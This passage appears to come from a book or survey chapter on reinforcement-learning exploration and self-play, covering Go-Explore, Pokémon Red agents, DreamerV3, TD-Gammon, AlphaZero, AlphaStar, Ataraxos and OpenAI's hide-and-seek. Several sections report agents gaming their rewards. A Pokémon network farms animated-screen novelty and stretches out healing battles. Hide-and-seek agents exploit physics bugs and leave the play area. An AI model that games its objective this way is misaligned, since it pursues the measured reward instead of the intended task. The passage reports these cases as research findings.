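| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
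| Venture | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

Go-Explore beat the average human in all 11 games and the best earlier method in ten. In the eleventh, Freeway, both methods reached the maximum score. Agent57 passed the human baseline across Atari at about the same time, but Ecoffet and colleagues left it out of their comparison because, they point out, it was tested on mostly deterministic games, which are easier.

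Knowledge of the game raised the scores much further. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers defined cells by the player's room, position, level and keys, which small hand-written programs read from the screen. The trained networks then averaged 1,731,645 points, more than the human world record of 1.2 million. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2019) described an early version that averaged over 650,000 points with such knowledge. The time limit of 400,000 frames restricted even the higher score. Without that limit, one network often passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of game time.

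Neither an ordinary player nor a robot in the real world can restore a saved state at will. The finished Go-Explore networks play from the start without restoring states, so this objection applies to how they learned, not to their scores. But restoring states during training makes the comparison with earlier methods less even, since those had to play their way back every time.

In a deterministic game, the program can repeat the recorded actions instead. *TopoExplore* (2026), which builds on Go-Explore, notes that these repeated actions count toward the episode's limit. If an episode allows 1,000 actions and the return takes 900, only 100 remain for exploration, and the player can never reach a place more than 1,000 actions from the start.

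Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a version that returns to cells by playing instead of restoring saved states. Its network receives a target cell as part of its input and learns with PPO to follow the best known route there, one cell at a time. This policy-based version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, well above earlier methods and human players, so Go-Explore does not depend on saved states. Both results used cells based on knowledge of the game, so the fair comparison for Montezuma's Revenge is with the 1,731,645 points scored by restoring states with such cells, not the 43,791 scored without them. Restoring states was still a large advantage, although the policy-based scores were still rising when training ended.

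Playing its way back also taught the network skills it could use to explore. Once it had learned to cross an obstacle, it didn't have to rediscover how through random actions. In both games, exploring with the trained policy eventually uncovered more than four times as many cells as random actions did.

A test with a simulated robot arm compared Go-Explore more directly with novelty bonuses. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. A method with count-based bonuses, using the same cells as Go-Explore, found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the networks trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials.

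### Pokémon Red

A bonus can also reward novelty unrelated to progress. Peter Whidden encountered this when he trained a network to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game. The player collects creatures, uses them in battles, and travels between towns to defeat eight gym leaders and finally the champion. Beating the game takes tens of thousands of decisions, many of which show no benefit until much later.

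Whidden first rewarded the network for reaching new screens. The program kept an archive of shrunken screen images and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed from all of them by more than a set threshold. The network soon learned to leave the first room, but then it stayed in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking. Whidden explains in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that the changing combinations of these animations kept producing screens that counted as new, and that collecting those rewards was easier than travelling to the next town. He raised the threshold so that the animations no longer counted, and the network began to explore the rest of the map.

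Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. A television showing random static would hold a curious player's attention forever, because every picture is new and unpredictable. Giving the network a list of objects instead of pixels would remove the flicker of the water, but Dharna and colleagues warn that the player might then find an endless source of novelty among the objects.

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) rewarded new places instead of new screens. Their network, trained with PPO, earned 0.005 the first time it visited each map position in an episode, so standing beside the water earned nothing. It also earned 2 for each event, such as winning an important battle, up to 2.5 for restoring a creature's health, and a further reward for raising its creatures' levels. The researchers skipped the opening errand and gave the player Squirtle,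 a creature with an advantage over the first gym leader, Brock. The goal was to complete about the first 20% of the game, up to the end of Cerulean City, the town of the second gym leader, Misty.

The table compares some of the versions with 30 games by skilled human players.

| Player | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Map positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,997 |
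| Standard network | 99% | 85% | 27% | 4,275 |
| No reward for new positions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 |
| Ten times the reward for new positions | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3,284 |
| Starting with Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 0% | 2,283 |

Without the exploration reward, the network hardly left its starting point. When that reward was ten times larger, the network wandered and avoided battles because they used up time. Even the standard network explored inefficiently. It needed about 25,300 steps to reach Cerulean City, while the human players needed about 11,200. Over their whole games, the human players also visited fewer than half as many positions as the network.

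The reward for healing caused the failure with Bulbasaur, another starting creature. Bulbasaur has an attack that drains health from its opponent, and so do the wild Zubats in a cave on the way to Cerulean City. Bulbasaur and a Zubat could keep restoring their own health by draining each other's, and the network learned to prolong these battles. It healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the standard network, and never reached the city.

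Another version let the network choose its first creature. It always took Charmander, although Squirtle is better against Brock, because Charmander's position in the room meant the reward for choosing came one step sooner. The discount factor was 0.997, so a reward 3,000 steps away counted for 0.997³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.01%, of its value. Beating Brock took more than 3,000 steps on average, so Squirtle's advantage had almost no influence on the choice.

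None of the networks that Pleines and colleagues trained reached the third gym. A small tree blocks the way. To get past it, the player has to obtain an item, use it to teach a creature the move Cut, and then use the move in front of the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of these steps, and rewarding them might have created another loophole.

A separate project did train a network to finish the game, with considerable help. According to *The Environment*, part of the project's documentation, play began after the opening errand with a creature that could learn Cut. The program supplied unlimited money, threw away unneeded items when the bag was full, taught the moves Strength and Surf, and solved the puzzles that require Strength. Outside battle, it used Surf and several other abilities automatically. Earlier versions also handled Cut, raised the creatures' statistics to the maximum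 and turned off wild battles, but the developers later removed that help. The network had to fight battles, find its way and learn to use Cut.

It also received information that a person would have to read or remember. According to *RL Algorithm and Policy*, its input included the screen, a map of visited positions, the contents of the bag, the creatures' statistics and a list of completed events from the game's memory. The network was small, with about 5 million weights.

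Saved states were important here too. Many copies of the game ran at once, and at first they spread out so widely that the network's experience was too varied to learn from. *The Swarm* describes a solution inspired by Go-Explore. Whenever one copy completed a required objective, all the others loaded its saved state. The developers acknowledged that the network might then not learn to cope with other situations, so they cleared the saved states after each completed game.

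Training without this much help remains unreliable. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that networks often repeat the same actions in a loop, keep opening menus or wander about. The system adds frequent rewards for small steps and safeguards against loops and repeated button presses. Its tasks are to leave the player's house, reach the tall grass outside the town and win the first battle against a rival.

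### Practising in a learned model

A player that rarely finds a reward can also try to learn more from each one. DreamerV3 does this by learning a model of the game and practising inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the program, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

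Like A3C, DreamerV3 trains an actor and a critic, but it trains a third network alongside them, the world model, which compresses each screen into a short description. It uses this description and an action to predict the next description, the reward and whether the episode will end. While the actor plays the real game, the program stores its experience and uses it to train the world model. The actor then plays on from stored situations inside the model for up to 16 steps. The actor and critic learn from these imagined sequences, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond the last step.

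The corridor game shows why this saves real play. Suppose the player has stepped left from cell 1 to the coin and back again, once each. An accurate model of those two moves is enough to simulate 16 moves back and forth, which collect eight coins, so the actor can learn to repeat the loop without having done so in the real game. But the player has to find the coin in the real game before the model can include it, so practice in the model does not replace exploration.

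The actor explores by keeping its choices partly random. Its training objective includes a small bonus for entropy, which is higher when the probabilities of the actions are more even. Large returns would outweigh this bonus, so the program scales them down to a range of about 1, but it leaves small returns as they are. For example, it divides estimated returns that range from 0 to 50 by 50, but does not enlarge those that range from 0 to 0.1. When rewards are rare, returns tend to be small, so the entropy bonus has more influence and the actor explores more.

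Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The best-known task was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game set in a large world of blocks that changes with each new game. Earlier programs had relied on recordings of human play or on a series of lessons designed for the game. DreamerV3 was the first to collect diamonds from scratch without either.

The player did receive intermediate rewards. It earned 1 point the first time in an episode that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The network still had to discover how to obtain each item, but the rewards gave it goals along the way to the diamond, much as the event rewards did in Pokémon Red.

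The researchers also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, where mining a block means holding down a button for many steps. This is difficult for a policy that chooses partly at random at every step. A policy with a 90% chance of continuing at each step would hold the button for 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts.

Hafner and colleagues counted how many trained players found a diamond at some point. By that measure, DreamerV3 succeeded reliably, while none of the other algorithms they tested found one. But a player could count as successful without finding a diamond in most episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the task only occasionally and suggests that DreamerV3's model may not retain information for long enough.

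Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of human play, so it did not start from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 obtained a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%, while a series of prompts directed it from one intermediate task to the next. A player trained in a learned model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as a network trained in a model of the game Doom did.

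## Self-play against a copy that also improves

In a two-player game, what a learner practises depends on its opponent, whereas Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every episode. In self-play, the learner plays against itself or an earlier version of itself. This opponent is always available, requires no expert knowledge, and gets stronger as the learner does.

### Equal opponents and endless circles

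A learner needs games whose results depend on how it plays. Suppose a beginner beats a champion in 1 game out of 1,000. If the beginner improves enough to double its chances, it wins 2 in 1,000, and it would take many thousands of games to notice the difference. An opponent who always loses is no more useful, because good and bad moves both lead to a win. Between equals, each side wins about half the games, and a slightly better move often changes the result. A copy is an equal at every stage, so the games get harder as fast as the learner improves.

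But a copy also shares the learner's weaknesses. If neither side ever attacks in a certain way, neither learns to defend against it. Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a network playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game against this network, rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25. Training therefore makes paper more likely. Once paper is common, scissors earns the most, and once scissors is common, rock does. After three such changes the network favours rock again, even though each version beat the one before it.

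Playing each option a third of the time is the only policy that no opponent can beat on average. The network keeps circling this policy without settling on it. Beating the latest copy therefore doesn't prove that the network has improved, so researchers also test their programs against people or fixed opponents.

### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s, Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon through self-play and came close to the level of the best human players. Given a position, its network estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon, which counts double. The same network chose the moves for both sides.

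After each move, the program changed the weights w by

Δw = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the estimate for position t, and the sum runs over all positions k up to t. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after one move, and λ is 0.7. The error of 0.10 corrects the estimates at full strength for the position before the move, at 0.7 of full strength for the one before it, and at 0.49 for the one before that. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

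With random weights on both sides, the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves. They still ended, because a backgammon checker moves backwards only when the opponent hits it. Within a few thousand games, the networks learned to hit, to avoid leaving single checkers exposed and to build blocking points. The best network that received only the raw board had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, whose input also included expert features.

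Tesauro then also gave the self-play networks Neurogammon's features, and they far surpassed Neurogammon. The well-known versions of TD-Gammon all had these features, so they relied on human knowledge even though they learned without human games. They did not learn when to double the stakes, and Tesauro added a formula for that after training. The table shows their results against top players, in points.

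| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Several top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 had trained longer and looked one move further ahead. According to the web article *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, version 2.1 had played 1.5 million training games. Forty games are too few to average out the luck of the dice, but Robertie, a former world champion, also judged the quality of the moves. He estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players.

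TD-Gammon chose moves well even though its estimates of a position's value were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. The positions it compared on any one turn were very similar, so the errors were similar too and largely cancelled out. If two positions are really worth 0.30 and 0.27 points and the network estimates them at 0.42 and 0.39, it still picks the better one.

The program also changed how people open the game. For 30 years, nearly all experts with a first roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, called slotting, risks a hit in return for a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon compared the two plays by rollout, playing each position to the end thousands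 of times with different dice, and splitting did better.

A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from serious competition. The tournament results were useful separate evidence, because TD-Gammon had played both sides of the rollouts, which could have favoured its own style.

### How much backgammon itself contributed

Earlier self-play programs had usually developed odd strategies that failed against good opponents. TD-Gammon's success might have come from its learning method or from something special about backgammon. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested this by replacing temporal-difference learning with hill-climbing, one of the simplest learning methods. Their network, the first champion, had 3,980 weights, all initially zero. The program made a challenger by adding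 random noise to the champion's weights, then played the two against each other. If the challenger won more than half the games, it became the new champion.

The networks improved quickly and then sank into mediocrity, because lucky dice often let a worse challenger win. Pollack and Blair made two changes to prevent this. The networks now played games in pairs, swapping sides and using the same dice, so that much of the luck cancelled out. A winning challenger also no longer replaced the champion but only pulled it a short way:

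new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

As training went on, the researchers also raised the threshold for victory from three games out of four to seven out of eight. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best networks from these experiments won about 45%.

Another experiment tested the value of an equal opponent. The champion and challenger each played the same third network, and the champion changed only if it lost all its games and the challenger won all its games. Against a weak third network, learning started fast and then slowed down. Against a strong one, it started very slowly and sped up as the chance of winning approached 50%. Runs that used the current champion as the third network did better than all of these.

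Pollack and Blair concluded that self-play and the nature of backgammon had contributed more to TD-Gammon's success than its learning method. They estimated each side's chance of winning at different stages of games that their final network played against itself. The chance typically stayed between 15% and 85% as long as the opposing checkers still had to pass each other, so an early mistake seldom decided the game. In Monopoly, by contrast, which also uses dice, an early lead in property tends to grow.

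Backgammon also has no draws. In chess, two copies could leave their weaknesses uncorrected by playing for a draw or by always playing the same kind of game. Pollack and Blair call this a mediocre stable state. Dice make it less likely in backgammon because they keep creating new positions.

Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, disputing that hill-climbing had matched his early results. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, and they did substantially better against it than Pollack and Blair's had. He suggested that hill-climbing had found only a linear approximation, which gives each feature of the board a fixed value. But a feature's value can change during a game. Holding the 7 point, for example, helps to block the opponent early on but becomes a liability once the other checkers are home.

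TD-Gammon learned such fixed values first, and they already made it better than a typical human beginner. The hill-climbing experiment is therefore good evidence that almost any learning method can produce a fair backgammon player through self-play, but it does not explain how TD-Gammon became so much stronger.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Go has no dice, and a single bad move can decide a game. David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, in *Nature* in 2017. It learned without human games. Like TD-Gammon, it learned to predict the winner from games against itself. It also used a deep search to find better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and trained the network to choose those moves itself.

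The network receives the current position and the seven before it, and has two outputs. The policy output p gives every move a probability. The value output v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

For each move of a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a tree of possible continuations. In every position s that is already in the tree, it takes the move a with the highest value of

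Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P(s, a) is the move's probability from the policy output. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves in the position. The second term, weighted by the constant c, favors moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.

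The table gives an invented example with three moves after 100 simulations, with c = 1.

| Move | P | Tries | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average so far. C has had poor results, but its bonus grows while the search tries other moves, so the search will try it again.

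If the search stopped here, the shares of the tries would be 80%, 19% and 1%. These shares, written π, become the training target for the policy output, which had given the moves 60%, 30% and 10%. The target for the value output is the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training changes the weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

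The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when p equals π. In the example, it is 0.66 before training and would be 0.54 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, with a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing too large.

The search improves on the network because it looks at the consequences of a move. If a promising move turns out to lose a group of stones five moves later, the simulations shift to other moves, and the network learns to avoid the mistake even without a search. The next search then starts from better probabilities and values. Training v to predict who actually wins keeps this process from reinforcing its own errors.

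AlphaGo Zero also needed a substitute for the dice. It added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, and for the first 30 moves of a training game it chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had tried them. The best network so far played all the training games until a new one won at least 55% of 400 games against it. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2018, dropped this test and always used the latest weights. It applied one method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

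| Program | Training time | Training games | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Won 91% of games against Elmo |
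| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 140 million | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Master was a later version of AlphaGo that had still learned from human games. Stockfish and Elmo were leading conventional programs. AlphaZero's training times look short because 5,000 specialised processors were producing games at once. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, did not need the rules for its search because it learned its own model of how moves change the game.

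### Choosing past versions as opponents

AlphaZero can look ahead because both players see the whole board. In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players see only part of the map, and strategies can form a cycle in which each beats the next. In StarCraft II, for example, an early attack can beat a player who invests in growth, growth can beat a cautious defence, and a cautious defence can beat an early attack. A learner that faces only its latest copy may forget how to counter a strategy that the copy has stopped using.

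Straka and colleagues describe such training as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy, and the outer loop decides which opponents it faces. OpenAI Five, a program for five-a-side Dota 2, used a simple outer loop. It played most of its games against its current self and about a fifth against past versions, more often choosing those that were still hard to beat. It learned with PPO from random weights, without human games. Its designers added rewards for progress, such as collecting gold or destroying towers, because a match lasts about 45 minutes and it is hard to judge any one action from the result alone. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none, with a limited choice of characters.

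AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, began by imitating recordings of human games, so it did not learn from scratch. Its networks then trained in a league. The main agents had to do well against the whole league, including its past members. Other networks, called main exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole.

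In rock-paper-scissors, a main agent that drifted towards rock would soon meet an exploiter that plays paper. Switching to scissors would beat the exploiter but lose to the old players still in the league that prefer rock. In 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on StarCraft II's official server.

### Ataraxos and the hidden pieces of Stratego

Two more recent programs use no human games, special rewards or league. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, which plays the board game Stratego. *Nature* published the work in 2026. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag. A player sees an enemy piece's type only when it fights. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, and earlier search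 methods for games with hidden information need too much computation at that scale.

In games with hidden information, the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. A bluff works only if the player sometimes makes the same move with a strong piece. As in rock-paper-scissors, the player has to choose each move with the right frequency, and ordinary self-play tends to cycle around those frequencies without settling on them.

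Ataraxos damps these circles with regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. For the network that moves the pieces, the reference policy picks a random piece and then a random legal move for it. The following example applies such a penalty to rock-paper-scissors, with random play as the reference. In each round, the new policy is the best answer to the previous one. In the last column, the best answer also takes the penalty into account, so each option's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected payoff. The percentages are rounded.

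| Round | Best answer without penalty | Rock, paper, scissors with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| 1 | Always paper | 33%, 42%, 25% |
| 2 | Always scissors | 28%, 36%, 36% |
| 3 | Always rock | 34%, 31%, 36% |
| 4 | Always paper | 35%, 33%, 32% |

With the penalty, the policy spirals in towards playing each move a third of the time. Random play is the best policy in this game, so a permanent penalty does no harm. In Stratego, random play is terrible, and a permanent penalty would keep the player from playing well. Ataraxos therefore starts with a strong penalty and large updates to its networks, and reduces both during training.

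The program remained underdeveloped when the researchers weakened the penalty too slowly. Weakening it too fast brought quick improvement at first, but the program's play became predictable, which often made it easy to exploit and left little variety to learn from.

The program uses three networks. A setup network arranges the pieces, and a move network moves them. Both learn from the results of the same self-play games. Once these two are trained, a belief network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. In self-play the program has access to every piece's identity, so it can supply the right answers. The belief network can learn, for instance, that a piece that has never moved is more likely to be a Bomb or the Flag, neither of which can move.

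In a match, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

1. The belief network produces many plausible versions of the hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the move network plays both sides for up to 40 moves from these versions and estimates the value of the positions it reaches.
3. The program averages the estimates for each candidate and makes one more learning update, which affects only the current decision.
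4. It picks a move at random according to the updated probabilities.

The update includes a second penalty, for departing from the move network's own probabilities. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 40%, and the search values the second move 0.02 higher. With the settings used in the match, the second move's probability rises to about 63%. The table shows how the parts of the search affect playing strength, measured in Elo points. A player with a 100-point lead normally wins about 64% of games.

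| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with beliefs based on random play | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1,733 |

Without that penalty, the program is much weaker with search than with no search. The search finds moves that work only against the move network's habits, which other opponents don't share.

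Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it again. He received a fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

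Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors for a week and 4 more for four days, which would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train. Ataraxos used about a thirtieth as many self-play games, so faster software and cheaper hardware cannot explain the whole difference in cost. The two programs never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works. But DeepNash lost to Niemeijer and most of the other highly ranked players who faced it at the 2023 world championship.

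The same approach produced strong players of other games with hidden information. In Barrage Stratego, which has only eight pieces a side, the version with search beat Niemeijer by 31 games to 14, with 5 draws. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, it set new records for teams of two to five.

### Generals.io with only wins and losses

The Generals.io network of Straka and colleagues used an even simpler form of self-play, in which it always played its current self rather than past versions. A small bonus for varied play helped keep it from settling on a narrow strategy too soon. It used no search or separate belief network in its matches, and ran on a laptop without a graphics processor.

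The distance between the bases grew over five stages, reaching 17 to 28 cells in the last. This gradual increase took the place of extra rewards at the start of training. Training moved to the next stage once the network won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. This opponent was used only to measure progress, not for training.

The player used in matches had a running average of the weights from roughly the last thousand rounds of training, so it could preserve answers to strategies that the current network had stopped using against itself. Near the end of training, it was still 32 Elo points stronger than the latest weights in direct games. Averaging provides some of the benefit of a pool of past opponents, but it requires almost no extra computation and affects only the player used in matches.

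An earlier Generals.io program from the same group had needed more help in training. It imitated human games, trained with a small population of networks and received rewards for gaining armies and land. Its developers reported that without these rewards, self-play led to an aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new program beat it in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure.

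Straka and colleagues therefore tested how much such extra rewards contribute. They gave each position a score Φ, which rises with a player's lead in armies and land, and added the change in this score to the reward after every move:

reward = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the usual reward for winning or losing, s is the old position and s′ is the new one. If a player takes a lead that raises Φ from 0 to 0.3, it earns 0.3, and it loses 0.3 if Φ falls back to 0. The extra rewards cancel out whenever play returns to the same position, so the player cannot collect them endlessly, unlike the coin in the corridor game. Adding rewards this way does not change which policy is best, but it gives the learner feedback long before the game ends. This early feedback matters in Generals.io, where self-play games last about 730 turns on average.

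The researchers trained four networks with the extra rewards and four without, on smaller maps and with one graphics processor each. After 24 hours, the networks with extra rewards were ahead by about 150 Elo points on average. After 48 hours, the average lead had shrunk to about 90 points. Of the four pairs of networks that began with the same random seed, two were level by then, and in the other two the network with extra rewards led by about 150 and 220 points.

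The extra rewards made early learning faster. They were not needed to reach the level of the best human players, because the final program beat those players without them after training on roughly ten times as much play. Straka and colleagues suspect that the advantage would keep shrinking with longer training, but the test ended too early to show whether it disappears.

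## How strategies appear during training, and which were new to humans

An Elo rating measures only how often a network wins. In a few projects, researchers also followed what the players did at each stage of training. Their results show how small changes can build up into a strategy, and which strategies people already knew.

### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained neural networks to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an area with random rooms and walls, three to nine movable boxes, and two ramps. Players can move, grab objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

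An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders earn 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Players lose 10 if they go too far outside the area. No reward depends on touching a box or a ramp. The players learned with PPO through self-play, and their strategies went through six phases.

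| Phase | Episodes so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 5 | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
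| 6 | Later | Hiders lock all the boxes as well as the ramps |

The counts are approximate. In a separate measurement of training speed, the fourth phase took 132 million episodes and 34 hours.

Hiders got no reward for building, so the first shelters had to develop from accidents. Suppose a lone hider happens to push a box into the seeker's line of sight and stays hidden for 10 steps longer than usual. Each of those steps earns 1 instead of −1, so the undiscounted return rises by 20. PPO then makes the actions that led to this gain slightly more likely. Once the hider often blocks one gap, it can increase the return further by blocking another or by locking the boxes so that the seeker cannot move them.

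The strategy in each later phase was useful only because of the phase before it. Seekers have no use for a ramp while the hiders stand in the open, and hiders waste time if they drag ramps away before any seeker has learned to use them. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a series of lessons that the players create for each other without a designer's plan.

The researchers had expected the fourth phase to be the last. Riding a box, which they call box surfing, works because they let players push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground. A seeker that stands on a box and grabs it therefore takes the box along. The players also exploited small errors in the simulated physics, and some hiders ran out of the play area behind boxes that they used as shields. Baker and colleagues regard these as flaws in the environment that future work should remove. The reward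 depended on whether hiders were in view, so it did not distinguish these exploits from shelter building.

The number of phases depended on the training setup. With random rooms and walls, all six appeared even when each team had one player and the number of boxes was fixed. Without walls, four appeared when team sizes varied and only two when each team had one player. All six phases also required giving the critic, the network that estimates future reward, information about the whole area during training. When it received only what the player saw, the seekers learned to use ramps, but with the same amount of computation the hiders never learned to defend against them.

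In one variant of the game, the seekers collected food and the hiders had to protect it. The hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

### Go openings found and then dropped

AlphaGo Zero also improved in small steps. A new network had to win 55% of its games against the best network to replace it, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. Ten such leads would add up to about 350 points, and the last network would win about 88% of games against the first, though cycling strategies can prevent the leads from adding up. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of DeepMind describes self-play as millions of tiny discoveries, each building on earlier ones.

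Go players learn joseki, established sequences of moves for the corners of the board, which people have refined over centuries. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero began to play the same sequences during its 40 days of training, although it had never seen a human game. It later dropped some of them in favour of sequences that people did not know. Professionals then studied the new joseki and adopted them in top-level competition.

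Self-play can explain both the discovery and the rejection of joseki. If the network finds a stronger reply for one side, the other side does worse by entering the sequence, so training makes that choice less likely. Similarly, the ramps in hide-and-seek stopped helping the seekers once the hiders learned to lock them.

The rediscovery is good evidence that these joseki are more than a human tradition, because the rules and self-play were enough to produce them. Silver also claims that AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki that people played, which is hard to verify because there are thousands.

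### When chess concepts become readable

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside AlphaZero's network as it learned chess to find out when the numbers in its layers began to contain information about concepts that chess players use, such as king safety.

The researchers trained AlphaZero for a million steps, each of which updated the weights using 4,096 positions, and saved copies along the way. They then fitted a probe for each combination of copy, layer and concept. A probe is a formula that predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 outputs. The correct values came from the chess program Stockfish 8 and from 116 small functions they wrote for features such as forks and pins. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

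For a concept with a range of values, they measured a probe's accuracy with

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the correct value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average of the correct values. Suppose four positions have mobility scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5. The squared errors add up to 1.5, and the squared distances from the average add up to 14, so r² is 1 − 1.5/14, or about 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

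The researchers kept the probes simple so that the probes could not compute the concepts themselves. They used the same positions throughout, so any rise in accuracy had to come from a change in the network. As a check, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

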